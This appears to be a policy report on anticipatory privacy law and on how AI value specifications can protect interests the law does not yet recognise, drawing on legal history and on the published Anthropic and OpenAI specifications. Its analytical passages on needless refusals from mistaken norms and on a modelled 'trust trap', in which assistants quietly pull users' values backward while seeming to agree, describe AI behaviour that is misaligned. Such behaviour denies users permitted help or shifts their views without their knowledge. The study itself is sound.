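The IT Law Wiki traces the 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to the HEW report. The guidelines were not binding, but they added a limit on data collection, which the HEW report lacked. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding treaty on data protection. It required extra safeguards for information about sensitive matters such as health, religion and political opinions.

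West Germany's planned 1983 census had more than 150 questions, and officials meant to use the answers to update local residents' registers as well as to compile statistics, according to *Privacy Law and History* (2013) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Citizens organised boycotts. The Constitutional Court suspended the census in April, before the count, and in December recognised a constitutional right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide how others use information about them. It accepted most of the questions but struck down the transfer of answers to the registers.

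The court held that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may avoid lawful acts, such as attending a political meeting, and that this damages democracy as well as the individual. On that view, the harm begins with the uncertainty, whether or not anyone misuses the data.

A sceptic could say that none of this was foresight, because Germans already knew what a state might do with registers of its population. Frohman, in *The Politics of Personal Information*, grants that people remained conscious of the Nazi past, but argues that the debate was mainly a response to new kinds of administrative power, which every Western society was trying to understand. The dispute is partly about how broadly one describes the harm, since states had used registers to persecute people before but had not routinely linked computerised welfare, tax and police files.

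The European Union adopted a data protection directive in 1995, and Sweden replaced its Data Act three years later to comply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It includes most of the 1973 principles in recognisable form, along with the limits on collection and storage that the British committee had wanted. It also adds fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Europe therefore had the norms early, but it took 45 years to introduce penalties that could worry a large company.

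### Laws that answered one scandal

Since Congress had left most private companies out of the Privacy Act, American protection grew in pieces, often after a particular scandal.

In September 1987, a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's family had rented from a video shop. The titles were innocent, but Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. The Act forbade shops to disclose what identifiable customers rented. An early draft also protected library borrowing, but Congress dropped that part. Because the Act covered video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", plaintiffs could later use it against streaming sites. It also required written consent each time a company disclosed a customer's viewing, so Netflix did not let its American customers share their viewing on Facebook until Congress relaxed the rule in 2013.

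Congress took longer to protect drivers' records. In 1989, a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 stopped states from giving such details to anyone who asked, but still let licensed investigators have them for approved purposes. For several years, it also let states sell the records to marketers unless the driver objected.

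California's breach notification law had the widest effect. In April 2002, an intruder got into a state computer holding payroll data on about 265,000 public employees, who heard about it only weeks later. The legislature passed the law within months. From July 2003, organisations had to tell Californians when someone had acquired their unencrypted names along with data such as Social Security numbers. The law did not cover medical records at first. Every other state had passed a version by 2018. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches to a regulator.

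These statutes show that lawmakers can react to harm quickly. Congress needed about a year to protect video rentals, perhaps because its members rented videos too. But a scandal draws attention to one kind of record, so for decades federal law protected Americans' video rentals more strongly than their book purchases. California avoided this problem because its legislators considered what the victims of any breach would need to know, not just those affected by the breach of the payroll computer.

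### Laws made early on purpose

Some legislators and diplomats have tried to act before harm occurs. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is the most cautious example. Supporters introduced the first version in 1995, when few people had taken a genetic test. They feared that patients would refuse useful tests, or stay out of research, if an insurer or employer could use the results against them. Business groups replied that hardly anyone had suffered such discrimination.

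A few cases had preceded the Act. Some states and employers had discriminated against carriers of the sickle-cell trait in the 1970s, and a railway company had secretly tested workers who reported wrist injuries, which led to a settlement in 2002. The Act was therefore an early response to those practices, and anticipatory mainly for the mass testing that came later. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or eligibility, and employers with at least 15 workers from using it in employment decisions. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

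The first jury verdict under the Act, in 2015, came in a case its sponsors had surely not imagined. A warehouse company near Atlanta compared two workers' DNA with faeces left on its premises to find out who was responsible. Neither man matched. The company argued that the Act covered only tests about disease, but the judge read "genetic test" as Congress had written it, and the jury found for the workers. I think the breadth of the text was lucky rather than needless, because the men had a real grievance that it happened to cover, even though nobody had learned anything about their health.

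The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a purer case of anticipation. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, soldiers and lawyers to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the United States was developing its own systems, but no army was known to have blinded soldiers with such weapons on any scale. The protocol, which took effect in 1998, bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

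Opponents had asked why a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy but not blind him. Supporters answered that blindness is permanent and severely disabling, and that a cheap, portable weapon could blind very large numbers of people. The protocol's precision limited its reach. It allows lasers that dazzle temporarily and excuses blindness that results incidentally from legitimate uses, such as attacking optical equipment.

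Chile went furthest in legislating against harm that had not yet happened. In October 2021, it amended its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Senator Guido Girardi had promoted the idea with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who warned that devices able to record and alter brain activity would soon be used outside the laboratory. The amendment required legislators to set the conditions for using such technology on people, but left all the detail to a later statute.

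Girardi then bought a headset made by Emotiv, an American company, to record electrical signals from his brain. He could not export his own recordings without a paid licence, but Emotiv kept them. He sued, and the company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The judgment shows that a court can apply a very general norm before anybody has written the details. It is weaker evidence that the norm was needed, because the plaintiff was the amendment's sponsor and had not suffered much. The court also relied on older Chilean laws about personal data and research on humans, which might have been enough without the amendment.

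The people behind these early laws mostly started with a wrong that others already condemned, as Warren and Brandeis had in 1890, and asked how someone might use a new technology to commit it. People condemned discrimination, cruelty in war and secret files before anyone linked them to genes, lasers or computers. The campaigns also included at least one person close to the technology, such as Hugosson in Sweden or Yuste in Chile, who could describe the danger before the public encountered it.

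It also helped that few organisations had much to lose yet. Ilshammar found that private companies took hardly any interest in the Swedish committee's work, and no industry depended on blinding people. The early laws tended to give way where money was already at stake. American life insurers kept their access to genetic tests, and Statistics Sweden kept its files.

### When nothing happens

An early law that works is hard to distinguish from one that nobody needed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that some harm will occur without a law. The law passes, and the harm never appears. If the law was certain to prevent the harm, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the harm would have been absent whether or not the law was needed. If the law had only a 20% chance of preventing it, the estimate should fall to about 17%, because a real danger would probably have caused harm despite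 the law.

If p is the chance of harm without a law and e is the chance that the law prevents it, the probability that the law was needed, given that no harm appeared, is pe / (pe + 1 − p). The better the law works, the less we can learn from the absence of harm about whether the law was needed. This is the selection problem for anticipatory norms. Historians can list the harms that law missed, because scandals leave victims, newspaper stories and lawsuits, but they have no comparable list of the harms that law prevented.

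Researchers can test whether a norm prevents harm by studying people it did not protect. American states adopted breach notification laws at different times, which let the economists Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compare them. They estimated in 2011 that the laws had cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit. The genetic discrimination law allows another comparison because it did not cover life insurers, which could still lawfully reject applicants over a test result. Some did, and Florida banned the practice in 2020. This suggests the fear of 1995 was reasonable, although health insurers might have behaved differently.

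The nearest comparison to the National Data Center is the central population register that Denmark set up in 1968. Researchers there routinely link health, education and income records under legal safeguards, and Denmark has not become the surveillance state that Gallagher's allies feared. Americans may have given up useful research to avoid a danger that good rules could have contained. Or Danish officials may have been more trustworthy than the American officials who were keeping files on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War in the same years.

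## Theories of why law waits and whether foresight can work

The legislators of Hesse and the diplomats who banned blinding lasers acted before much harm had occurred, but most lawmakers act later. Some explanations for this delay concern how courts and parliaments work, and a company writing its own value specification can ignore those. Others concern the limits of what anyone can know or want in advance, and they apply to companies too.

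### Waiting for a plaintiff or for voters

Courts wait because judges decide disputes, and a dispute needs somebody with an injury. American federal courts apply this requirement strictly. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It held that the same false mark did the other 6,332 no concrete harm while it stayed in the company's files.

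There is a decent argument for waiting, even though it looks callous. A ruling binds people who took no part in the case. A judge should therefore know the facts and hear from two sides, each with a reason to expose the other's omissions, but the judge in Manola's case heard from only one.

Legislatures can act without a plaintiff, but they have limited time and usually spend it on what voters or organised groups demand. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, explains why demand tends to come late. People expect the benefits of a new technology and receive them quickly and individually, while the harms are often unexpected, delayed and spread across many people. By the time enough people have noticed the harms, companies and their customers depend on the technology. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson adds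 the economist Mancur Olson's point that an industry with a lot at stake will organise, while a public whose members each have little at stake mostly will not.

Governments have tried to anticipate harm from new technologies with formal technology assessments and environmental impact studies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, these rarely guided decisions in advance, and many became paperwork. One advantage of waiting for public demand is that someone has asked for the burdens a law imposes.

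A developer faces neither obstacle, so if these were the only causes of delay, specifications could often come before the harm.

### Hart's toy car

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the difficulty went deeper. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who wrote it were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and had not considered a child's electric toy car.

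Hart says that legislators who ban vehicles from a park have two handicaps. They are ignorant of fact, since they cannot list everything that people might one day bring into the park. They also have what he calls a "relative indeterminacy of aim". They have decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but they have never compared quiet with the pleasure of children who own toy cars. Because they made no decision about toy cars, the judge has to make one.

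Better forecasting helps with ignorance of fact but much less with unsettled aims. If someone had warned the rule-makers about toy cars, they could have decided early whether to allow them, but without hearing how loud the cars were or seeing how much the children enjoyed them.

The same can happen with a specification. Suppose its writers tell a model to protect the privacy of people whom users talk about, and a user then pastes in a partner's messages and asks whether they are abusive. The writers may sincerely value both privacy and the user's safety without having decided how much of one to give up for the other.

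Hart warns against trying to escape this by writing ever more detailed rules, because lawmakers then settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He describes two ways legal systems leave room for later decisions. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate", then let an agency define the phrase after studying the industry and hearing arguments. Or the law may require everyone to take reasonable care. A driver, for example, must then judge what is reasonable, and may learn only from a court that he judged wrongly.

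Hart did think that firm rules made in advance could work for some conduct, killing for example. The circumstances of killings vary enormously, but very few change our view of the act, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to list as exceptions.

This suggests testing an early norm by asking whether the act it bans is wrong in almost every circumstance. The ban on blinding lasers passes fairly well, since blinding people on purpose is hardly ever acceptable. A ban on linking personal records would fail, because whether linking is good or bad depends on who does it and why.

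Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was mistaken to think law is necessarily more open than the language of its rules. If Schauer is right, a legal system could apply its rules as written and accept some bad results, so judges would not have to choose how to treat unforeseen cases. But this would not give rule-makers more foresight. A park keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles would have to confiscate toy cars, even if the people who wrote the ban had never thought about them.

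### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can control a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge proposed ways to respond to his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma and engage much less with his answers. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and to prefer many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. On this view, being able to change course when harm appears matters more than being able to predict it.

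*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience with the dilemma since then and finds that its extreme version, in which control always comes too early or too late, is false. Regulators did well when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, someone who knows nothing about a new engine can still predict what its exhaust will do to people's lungs. Regulation did eventually make cars cleaner, though manufacturers had already put millions of dirty ones on the road.

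Regulators also did well with nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma. Apart from Chernobyl, civilian reactors have caused very few public deaths. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, competent organisations ran fairly few plants, and almost everyone agreed that the danger needed controlling.

According to the article, regulators have had much more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. A general-purpose AI assistant has broad capabilities, and many of its effects depend on what users come to expect of it. Its developer therefore starts out knowing little about those effects, much as Collingridge would predict.

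But the developer may keep control for longer than a car maker does. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change the model's behaviour for all users at once, sometimes within days. It loses this advantage when it releases a model for download, because it can't recall the copies.

### When the technology changes the values

Some philosophers of technology doubt the assumption made so far, that the interest always exists beforehand and only needs somebody to notice it. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, quote the claim of Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues that the joint evolution of technology and society "does not halt at the door of morality". If a technology helps create the values by which people later judge it, some interests may not exist beforehand for anyone to find.

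Van de Poel and Kudina follow the philosopher John Dewey in treating values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience to judge new situations. A technology can create a situation that feels wrong before anybody can say what the problem is. People then try out the values they already have, and may reinterpret one of them for that one case. Van de Poel and Kudina call this value dynamism, and their example is the privacy objections to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. They call it value adaptation when the new interpretation spreads to other cases, and value emergence when no existing value helps and people work out a new one.

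Emergence, in which people form an interest only after living with a technology, is the main threat to anticipation. A forecaster could know exactly what a future device would do and still miss such an interest.

The evidence that this happens often is fairly weak. The purest example in the article is an imaginary society with no concept of justice, whose hungry members discover that sharing food works better than hoarding it. The real-world example is sustainability, which became a global concern after a United Nations commission reported on it in 1987. But van de Poel and Kudina note that the term dates from 1713, when Germans were worried about how to replenish their forests, and that Plato was already concerned about the effects of farming and mining.

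Europeans gained a "right to be forgotten" in 2014, which lets them ask for the removal of old or misleading information about themselves online. Van de Poel and Kudina class this as adaptation, but they report a reviewer's objection that the idea was older, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind after a period of rehabilitation. Someone in 1990 could have asked what that law was for and realised that a permanent, searchable archive would defeat its purpose. Warren and Brandeis used the same method on the hidden camera. In 1990, that method would not have settled how to balance forgetting against the public's interest in the record, which is an unsettled aim of the kind Hart described.

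Value change therefore probably limits foresight less than Swierstra's phrase suggests, though nobody can rule out that new values really do emerge. If unease comes before anyone can name the problem, as the account suggests, a developer who looks for unease among users might find an interest before they articulate it. But people would already be using the technology by then, so the resulting norm would often be early rather than anticipatory.

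### Old law or new lines

If most new interests are old ones in new circumstances, existing law might already protect them. Dickinson argues that it mostly does. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church, for example, hailed printing as a "divine art" but later saw it as a danger. Yet the general law of contract, fraud and injury already exists before the new rules are written, and judges can extend it case by case without knowing what people will invent next.

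Dickinson thinks laws written for a particular technology usually turn out worse. Legislators lack the detailed and changing knowledge they would need, and large companies have the most influence over the result. Agencies then find their own rules too slow and legally risky to update. His recent example is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. Two small networks were affected: Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

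His statement that "Harm is still harm" is the weakest part of his argument, because it helps a plaintiff only once a court agrees that what happened to her was a harm. New York's highest court found no basis in general law for Abigail Roberson's claim, while Georgia's found a right of privacy in much the same legal materials. General principles can cover new facts, but victims may have to wait years for judges willing to apply them.

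In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that lawmakers should draw firm lines early. The half measures are transparency requirements, efforts to reduce bias, company ethics codes and giving individuals more control over their data. They consider these worthwhile but insufficient, because lawmakers who go straight to such safeguards never ask whether a particular system should exist at all. They cite facial recognition, which lawmakers and companies addressed with ethical principles and consent requirements while other companies collected enormous numbers of images of faces from the open web. They recommend banning the most dangerous designs and uses outright.

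They do not expect voluntary restraint to last, since a few cautious companies can't stop the rest from selling a profitable product. They would presumably consider a value specification another half measure, because a company imposes it on itself.

Hartzog and colleagues disagree with Dickinson less than the titles suggest. They also think that technology-specific rules can become outdated and that general standards adapt well. Alongside the prohibitions, they recommend broad duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, which American law has used for centuries. Dickinson accepts that new law is sometimes necessary.

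The main disagreement is over what becomes harder to undo with time. Dickinson worries about a bad law that nobody repeals, while Hartzog and his co-authors worry about a harmful business that grows too profitable to prohibit. The history of data protection gives some support to both sides. Congress took 25 years to relax its consent rule for video records, and data brokers are still in business half a century after the HEW report.

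### Rules, standards and the price of a mistake

General duties also have drawbacks, which the legal economist Louis Kaplow set out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a comparison that many legal scholars still use. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit before anyone drives. A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards how fast was too fast.

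A rule, such as a speed limit, usually takes more work to create, because somebody has to find out in advance what speed is safe. A standard, such as a requirement to drive safely, usually takes more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to work it out. The better choice depends largely on how often the situation arises. If the research for a rule takes 1,000 hours, and a standard takes drivers and courts one extra hour per case, the rule saves time overall after 1,000 cases. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains that how detailed the law should be is a separate question. A court can draw very fine distinctions when it applies a standard.

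A popular AI model handles common situations millions of times, which strengthens the case for writing rules for them. For unforeseen harms, there is a stronger case for standards, because nobody yet knows what to research in order to write a rule.

But courts publish many of their decisions, which has gradually given "reasonable care" a more definite meaning. A model applies its specification's standards in private conversations, and may apply them differently from one conversation to the next. Unless the developer collects difficult cases and publishes its view of them, users won't get the predictability that precedents provide.

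A simple calculation shows how confident a rule-maker needs to be before adopting an early norm. Let p be the probability that the norm is right. If it is right, it prevents harm worth h each year. If it is wrong, it costs c each year in needless refusals, paperwork or lost uses. The expected benefit is p times h, and the expected cost is (1 − p) times c, so the norm is worth adopting when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (h + c).

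If the harm is four times the cost, the rule-maker needs only a little more than a 20% chance of being right. An early norm can therefore be worth having even when it is probably wrong. But the formula is easy to abuse, since an advocate can justify almost any norm by imagining a large enough harm.

This version assumes good norms and mistakes last equally long, which is often untrue. Suppose a good norm provides a benefit for g years before law or custom would have provided it anyway, and a mistaken norm stays in force for m years before someone removes it. The condition becomes p × h × g > (1 − p) × c × m. The table uses invented durations and assumes h and c are equal.

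| Kind of norm | Years a good norm is useful (g) | Years a mistake lasts (m) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Specification that the company corrects quickly | 10 | 0.5 | About 5% |
| The same, but the company drops good norms after a year | 1 | 0.5 | About 33% |
| Specification whose mistakes nobody notices | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A document that is easy to revise can therefore include a rule on much weaker evidence than a statute would need. This puts Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions in numerical terms, and it is probably the best theoretical argument for using specifications to protect interests that the law does not yet recognise.

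The lower rows show how the company can lose the advantage. A user who gets a needless refusal may leave without complaining, so the mistake stays in the text. The company can also delete a good norm in an afternoon if it hurts sales, as quickly as it can delete a bad one.

Hart's argument raises a different difficulty, which is that there may be no fact for p to measure if nobody has weighed the competing interests yet. One answer is to treat p as the chance that people who later face the situation will endorse the norm. That works only if their endorsement is reasonably independent of the technology.

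### A model of moving norms

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model how AI assistants could affect their users' values. In their main model, everyone in a population has a personal assistant that learns its user's values, so the model applies to value specifications only by analogy.

The model treats values as positions in a space. V is the user's position, and M is the assistant's estimate of it. E is the position that best fits current social conditions, so a user far from E gets on less well with other people. Four numbers control the movement:

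- a is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards M
- l is how quickly the assistant updates M towards V
- w is how quickly the user learns from society directly
- v is how fast E drifts

The simplest version has one user and one assistant, and E drifts steadily in one direction. The positions then change at these rates:

change in V = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = l(V − M)

Eventually V and M both move at the same speed as E, each a fixed distance behind it. The assistant's rate of change must then equal v, so V − M = v / l. Putting this into the equation for the user gives v = −a(v / l) + w(E − V), and rearranging gives the user's lag:

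E − V = (a + l) / (l × w) × v

With a = 0.1, l = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 when a = 0. The assistant has therefore doubled the distance between its user and current norms by pulling the user back towards values the user held a little earlier.

The formula also equals (v / w) × (1 + a / l), so the damage depends on the assistant's pull, a, relative to its learning rate, l. If the assistant learned ten times faster, the lag would fall to 0.044.

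Users might not notice any of this, because the distance between user and assistant is v / l, or 0.02, no matter how strong the pull is. The assistant therefore seems to agree with the user, who keeps using it while both fall behind social norms. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation, they made a large, sudden change to the social norms. Users with a weak pull (a = 0.1) recovered quickly, while users with a strong pull (a = 0.5) stayed far from the new norms and kept using their assistants heavily.

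In an extension of the model, society's norms also follow the population's values, as they would if institutions responded to public opinion. If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, and a equals l, norms move at a third of the speed that outside conditions alone would produce, compared with half if the assistants exert no pull. If legislatures wait for public demand, such assistants could make them wait longer.

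In the model, people should adapt to every drift in norms, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. If a society were turning against human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might be protective.

An appendix models something closer to a value specification by adding a developer's constitution, a fixed point towards which every assistant leans. In the example, two groups live in conditions that suit values of +1 and −1, and the constitution sits at 0. If the constitution pulls on users as strongly as their own learning does, and the groups have no contact, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. A single fixed document could therefore reduce differences between communities that never meet.

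The assistant's learning rate is analogous to how often a developer revises its specification. A specification that the developer never revised would hold users to the norms of the year it was written. But the analogy does not extend to anticipation, because the assistant in the main model learns only from its user's past, whereas people who write a specification can aim at norms they expect society to reach later. In the appendix's equations, a constitution ahead of users would pull them forward.

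That makes later acceptance of a norm harder to interpret. If hundreds of millions of people talk to a model trained on a norm, and most of them come to endorse that norm, the developer may have foreseen their view or helped to produce it. An evaluator could try to tell which by comparing heavy users with similar people who rarely use the model.

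## What published specifications say about interests the law does not protect

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both contain norms that a court would seldom enforce. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid encouraging dependence that people would regret. OpenAI wants GPT to keep a user's pregnancy out of an email it drafts to her colleagues. Anthropic mostly writes such norms as considerations that it trains Claude to weigh, while OpenAI mostly writes them as ranked rules with examples.

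### What Anthropic asks Claude to notice

In the constitution of January 2026, Anthropic lists five things that Claude should attend to when somebody makes a request:

- **Immediate desires:** what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.
- **Final goals:** the purpose behind the request. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices.
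- **Background desiderata:** unstated standards that the answer should meet, such as staying in the programming language the user already uses.
- **Autonomy:** the user's right to decide matters within their own life. Claude may disagree with a way of fixing the bug, but should then fix it that way.
- **Wellbeing:** the user's long-term flourishing. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress.

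Anthropic uses the term "background desiderata" for preferences that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. These come closest to what this report calls unarticulated interests, though most are too trivial ever to become rights. Legislators cannot easily collect such preferences, but a model can often guess them from a person's messages.

All five considerations concern what Anthropic calls principals, the users and businesses whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Everyone else is a third party, whose interests Claude should consider without taking orders from them. If Stevens had asked Claude to help him sell Marion Manola's photograph, she would have been a third party. The five considerations would have given Claude plenty of guidance about Stevens but almost none about her, so her protection would have depended on Claude's wider ethical values.

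### Reliance, privacy and power

Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that the person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless they have said they want to become a better programmer. Anthropic wants Claude to give emotional support to people who seek it, while also caring that they have other support in their lives.

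This test can protect interests that nobody has claimed, since it depends on what people would say if they thought about it. It is also hard to check, because two readers of the same conversation could disagree about what the user would endorse. The user may not have a settled view either, which is the problem Hart saw in the rule about vehicles in the park.

Anthropic wants Claude to weigh privacy among many values when a request might do harm, including access to information, creative work and the protection of vulnerable people, but does not rank them. Anthropic is firmer where law already exists, and does not let a business direct Claude to collect users' data illegally. So where the privacy guidance goes beyond the law, Claude may decide that another value outweighs privacy.

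Anthropic departs furthest from existing law in a passage about political power. Anthropic warns there that current laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power or to account for what capable AI systems can do. It therefore asks Claude to consider what checks and balances are for, such as stopping powerful people from escaping accountability, and says Claude's support for them need not depend on a law requiring them. Brandeis used the same method in his wiretapping dissent, with the same weakness. The passage describes a danger well in advance but does not identify any particular act as forbidden, so it would be hard to score as a hit or a false alarm.

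### OpenAI's values and its order of authority

OpenAI published the eighth version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America summarises its five underlying values. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Minimising harm covers firm safety limits and the foreseeable consequences of what GPT does. Honesty and transparency require GPT to be truthful about what it knows, what it has done and where it is unsure. Facilitating human agency means leaving people better able to understand their situation and make their own decisions. Care extends to everyone affected by the work, and includes following social and professional norms.

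These values often conflict, and OpenAI handles many of the conflicts with what it calls the chain of command. Each principle has a level that determines who can change it, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains:

| Level | Who can change the principle |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, by any instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, according to the product or the user's age |
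| Developer | The company or programmer building on GPT |
| User | The user, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | Anyone in the conversation, even implicitly, if the context is clear |

OpenAI wants as many principles as possible at the lowest level, to give users freedom and avoid paternalism. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that firm limits remain only where people need protection. Bans on using GPT for persecution or mass surveillance are among the firmest.

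Bystanders fit awkwardly into this scheme because each level concerns who may change a rule, and bystanders may change none. GPT needs "explicit and specific permission" before it causes side effects that harm other people more than social convention accepts, but the user can give that permission without consulting the person who would be harmed. OpenAI has moved this principle from root level, where it was in the August version, to user level. The change made Mowshowitz sad, although he reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus model that it makes no practical difference. Root-level rules still limit what a user can permit. Mowshowitz notes that the new text puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information as a reason for these rules, and he thinks it should have kept the emphasis on physical harm.

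The new principle on social and professional norms gives bystanders more protection. OpenAI reasons that GPT's work affects people who are mentioned in it or who later rely on it. When a user asks for a reference letter for a former employee, for example, the employee's career depends on the result. The principle is only a default, and it is a standard in Kaplow's sense because OpenAI leaves GPT to work out which norms apply to references.

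### What GPT may do with what it remembers

The most specific new protections concern memory. GPT can now draw on earlier conversations, stored memories, files and search results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the new rules for using them. GPT should not bring up information "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misread or about to reach the wrong audience. A single request does not count as a lasting preference unless the user says so. GPT should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and must not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has.

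OpenAI calls one of these requirements contextual integrity. The term comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in the 2000s that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant and later asks for help with a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. If it did, American privacy law would give her little help, since the tort of disclosing private facts usually requires wide publicity, and she would have sent the message herself.

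A norm like this could count as anticipation because it has a date and someone could clearly violate it. But the underlying idea was two decades old, and people had been using assistants with memory for more than two years. OpenAI has applied an accepted principle to a new product, which is useful and may well be ahead of the law.

### Guessing what people "really" want

OpenAI is wary of letting GPT anticipate norms that the law has not yet articulated. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company accepts that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not foresee. But it also warns against a model that "privately decides" what people really want or how a future society ought to choose, and so replaces other people's judgement with its own.

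As a compromise, OpenAI has GPT consider how a user might react to more information or more time to think, and mention it. For example, GPT can tell a user about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But GPT must not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism, but its test of reliance gives more weight to such predictions.

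In one of the new examples, a user who once told GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and refusing outright as violations. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

A model can ask the user, but it can't ask a colleague the user is writing about, let alone a future public that might come to see some present practice as an injury. OpenAI's warning therefore leaves whoever writes the Spec to foresee most harms to these people. OpenAI had taken a similar position in March 2026, when it argued that models should not use their own view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey.

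Anyone relying on the text for foresight therefore needs it to settle hard cases, so Mowshowitz's complaint about overdetermined examples, in which every consideration favours the same answer, matters here. He had similarly criticised an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* for setting its examples in the most convenient possible world. The pregnancy example fits his complaint because the woman gains nothing if her colleagues find out, so nothing weighs against her privacy. The case would be harder if she asked for an email explaining why she cannot travel next month, since any honest reason would hint at the pregnancy and a vague one might annoy her manager. The lava cake example is better because GPT can err in two opposite directions, but it doesn't show how to answer a user who has already made four exceptions that week.

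Readers agree about easy examples, so OpenAI can use them to test whether a model has learned a rule at all. To write the answer to a hard case, OpenAI would have to decide how to balance two interests before seeing many real conversations, and Hart warned lawmakers against settling such questions in advance. But easy examples give the least guidance on unfamiliar situations, where a new harm is most likely to appear.

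### A colleague's health

An example makes it easier to assess the choice between specific rules and trained judgement. Suppose Sam pastes public posts by a colleague, Dana, into an assistant and asks what illness she has. In the posts, Dana has written about being tired, giving up alcohol and the price of parking at the hospital.

Dana has an interest in people not assembling her harmless remarks into a diagnosis, but the law protects it poorly. American medical privacy law mainly binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. Prosser's privacy torts don't apply well because Dana published the posts herself and Sam has told nobody. European law gives extra protection to health data, including health facts that can be inferred from other data, but the GDPR exempts purely personal activity. That exemption probably wouldn't cover Sam if he asked on behalf of their employer.

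A specific rule would deal with the request directly. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Naming Dana's probable illness would break that rule on most readings. The model would refuse no matter what story Sam told, Dana would get the same protection from every user, and an evaluator could count the failures, as OpenAI does. Before the October revision, OpenAI reported overall compliance with the Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

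The rule would also apply to a friend who is frightened by Dana's posts and asks whether they suggest she might kill herself. It might not apply to a manager who pastes in posts by ten employees and asks who is likely to miss work next year, because the manager never mentions health, even though the answer would depend mostly on it.

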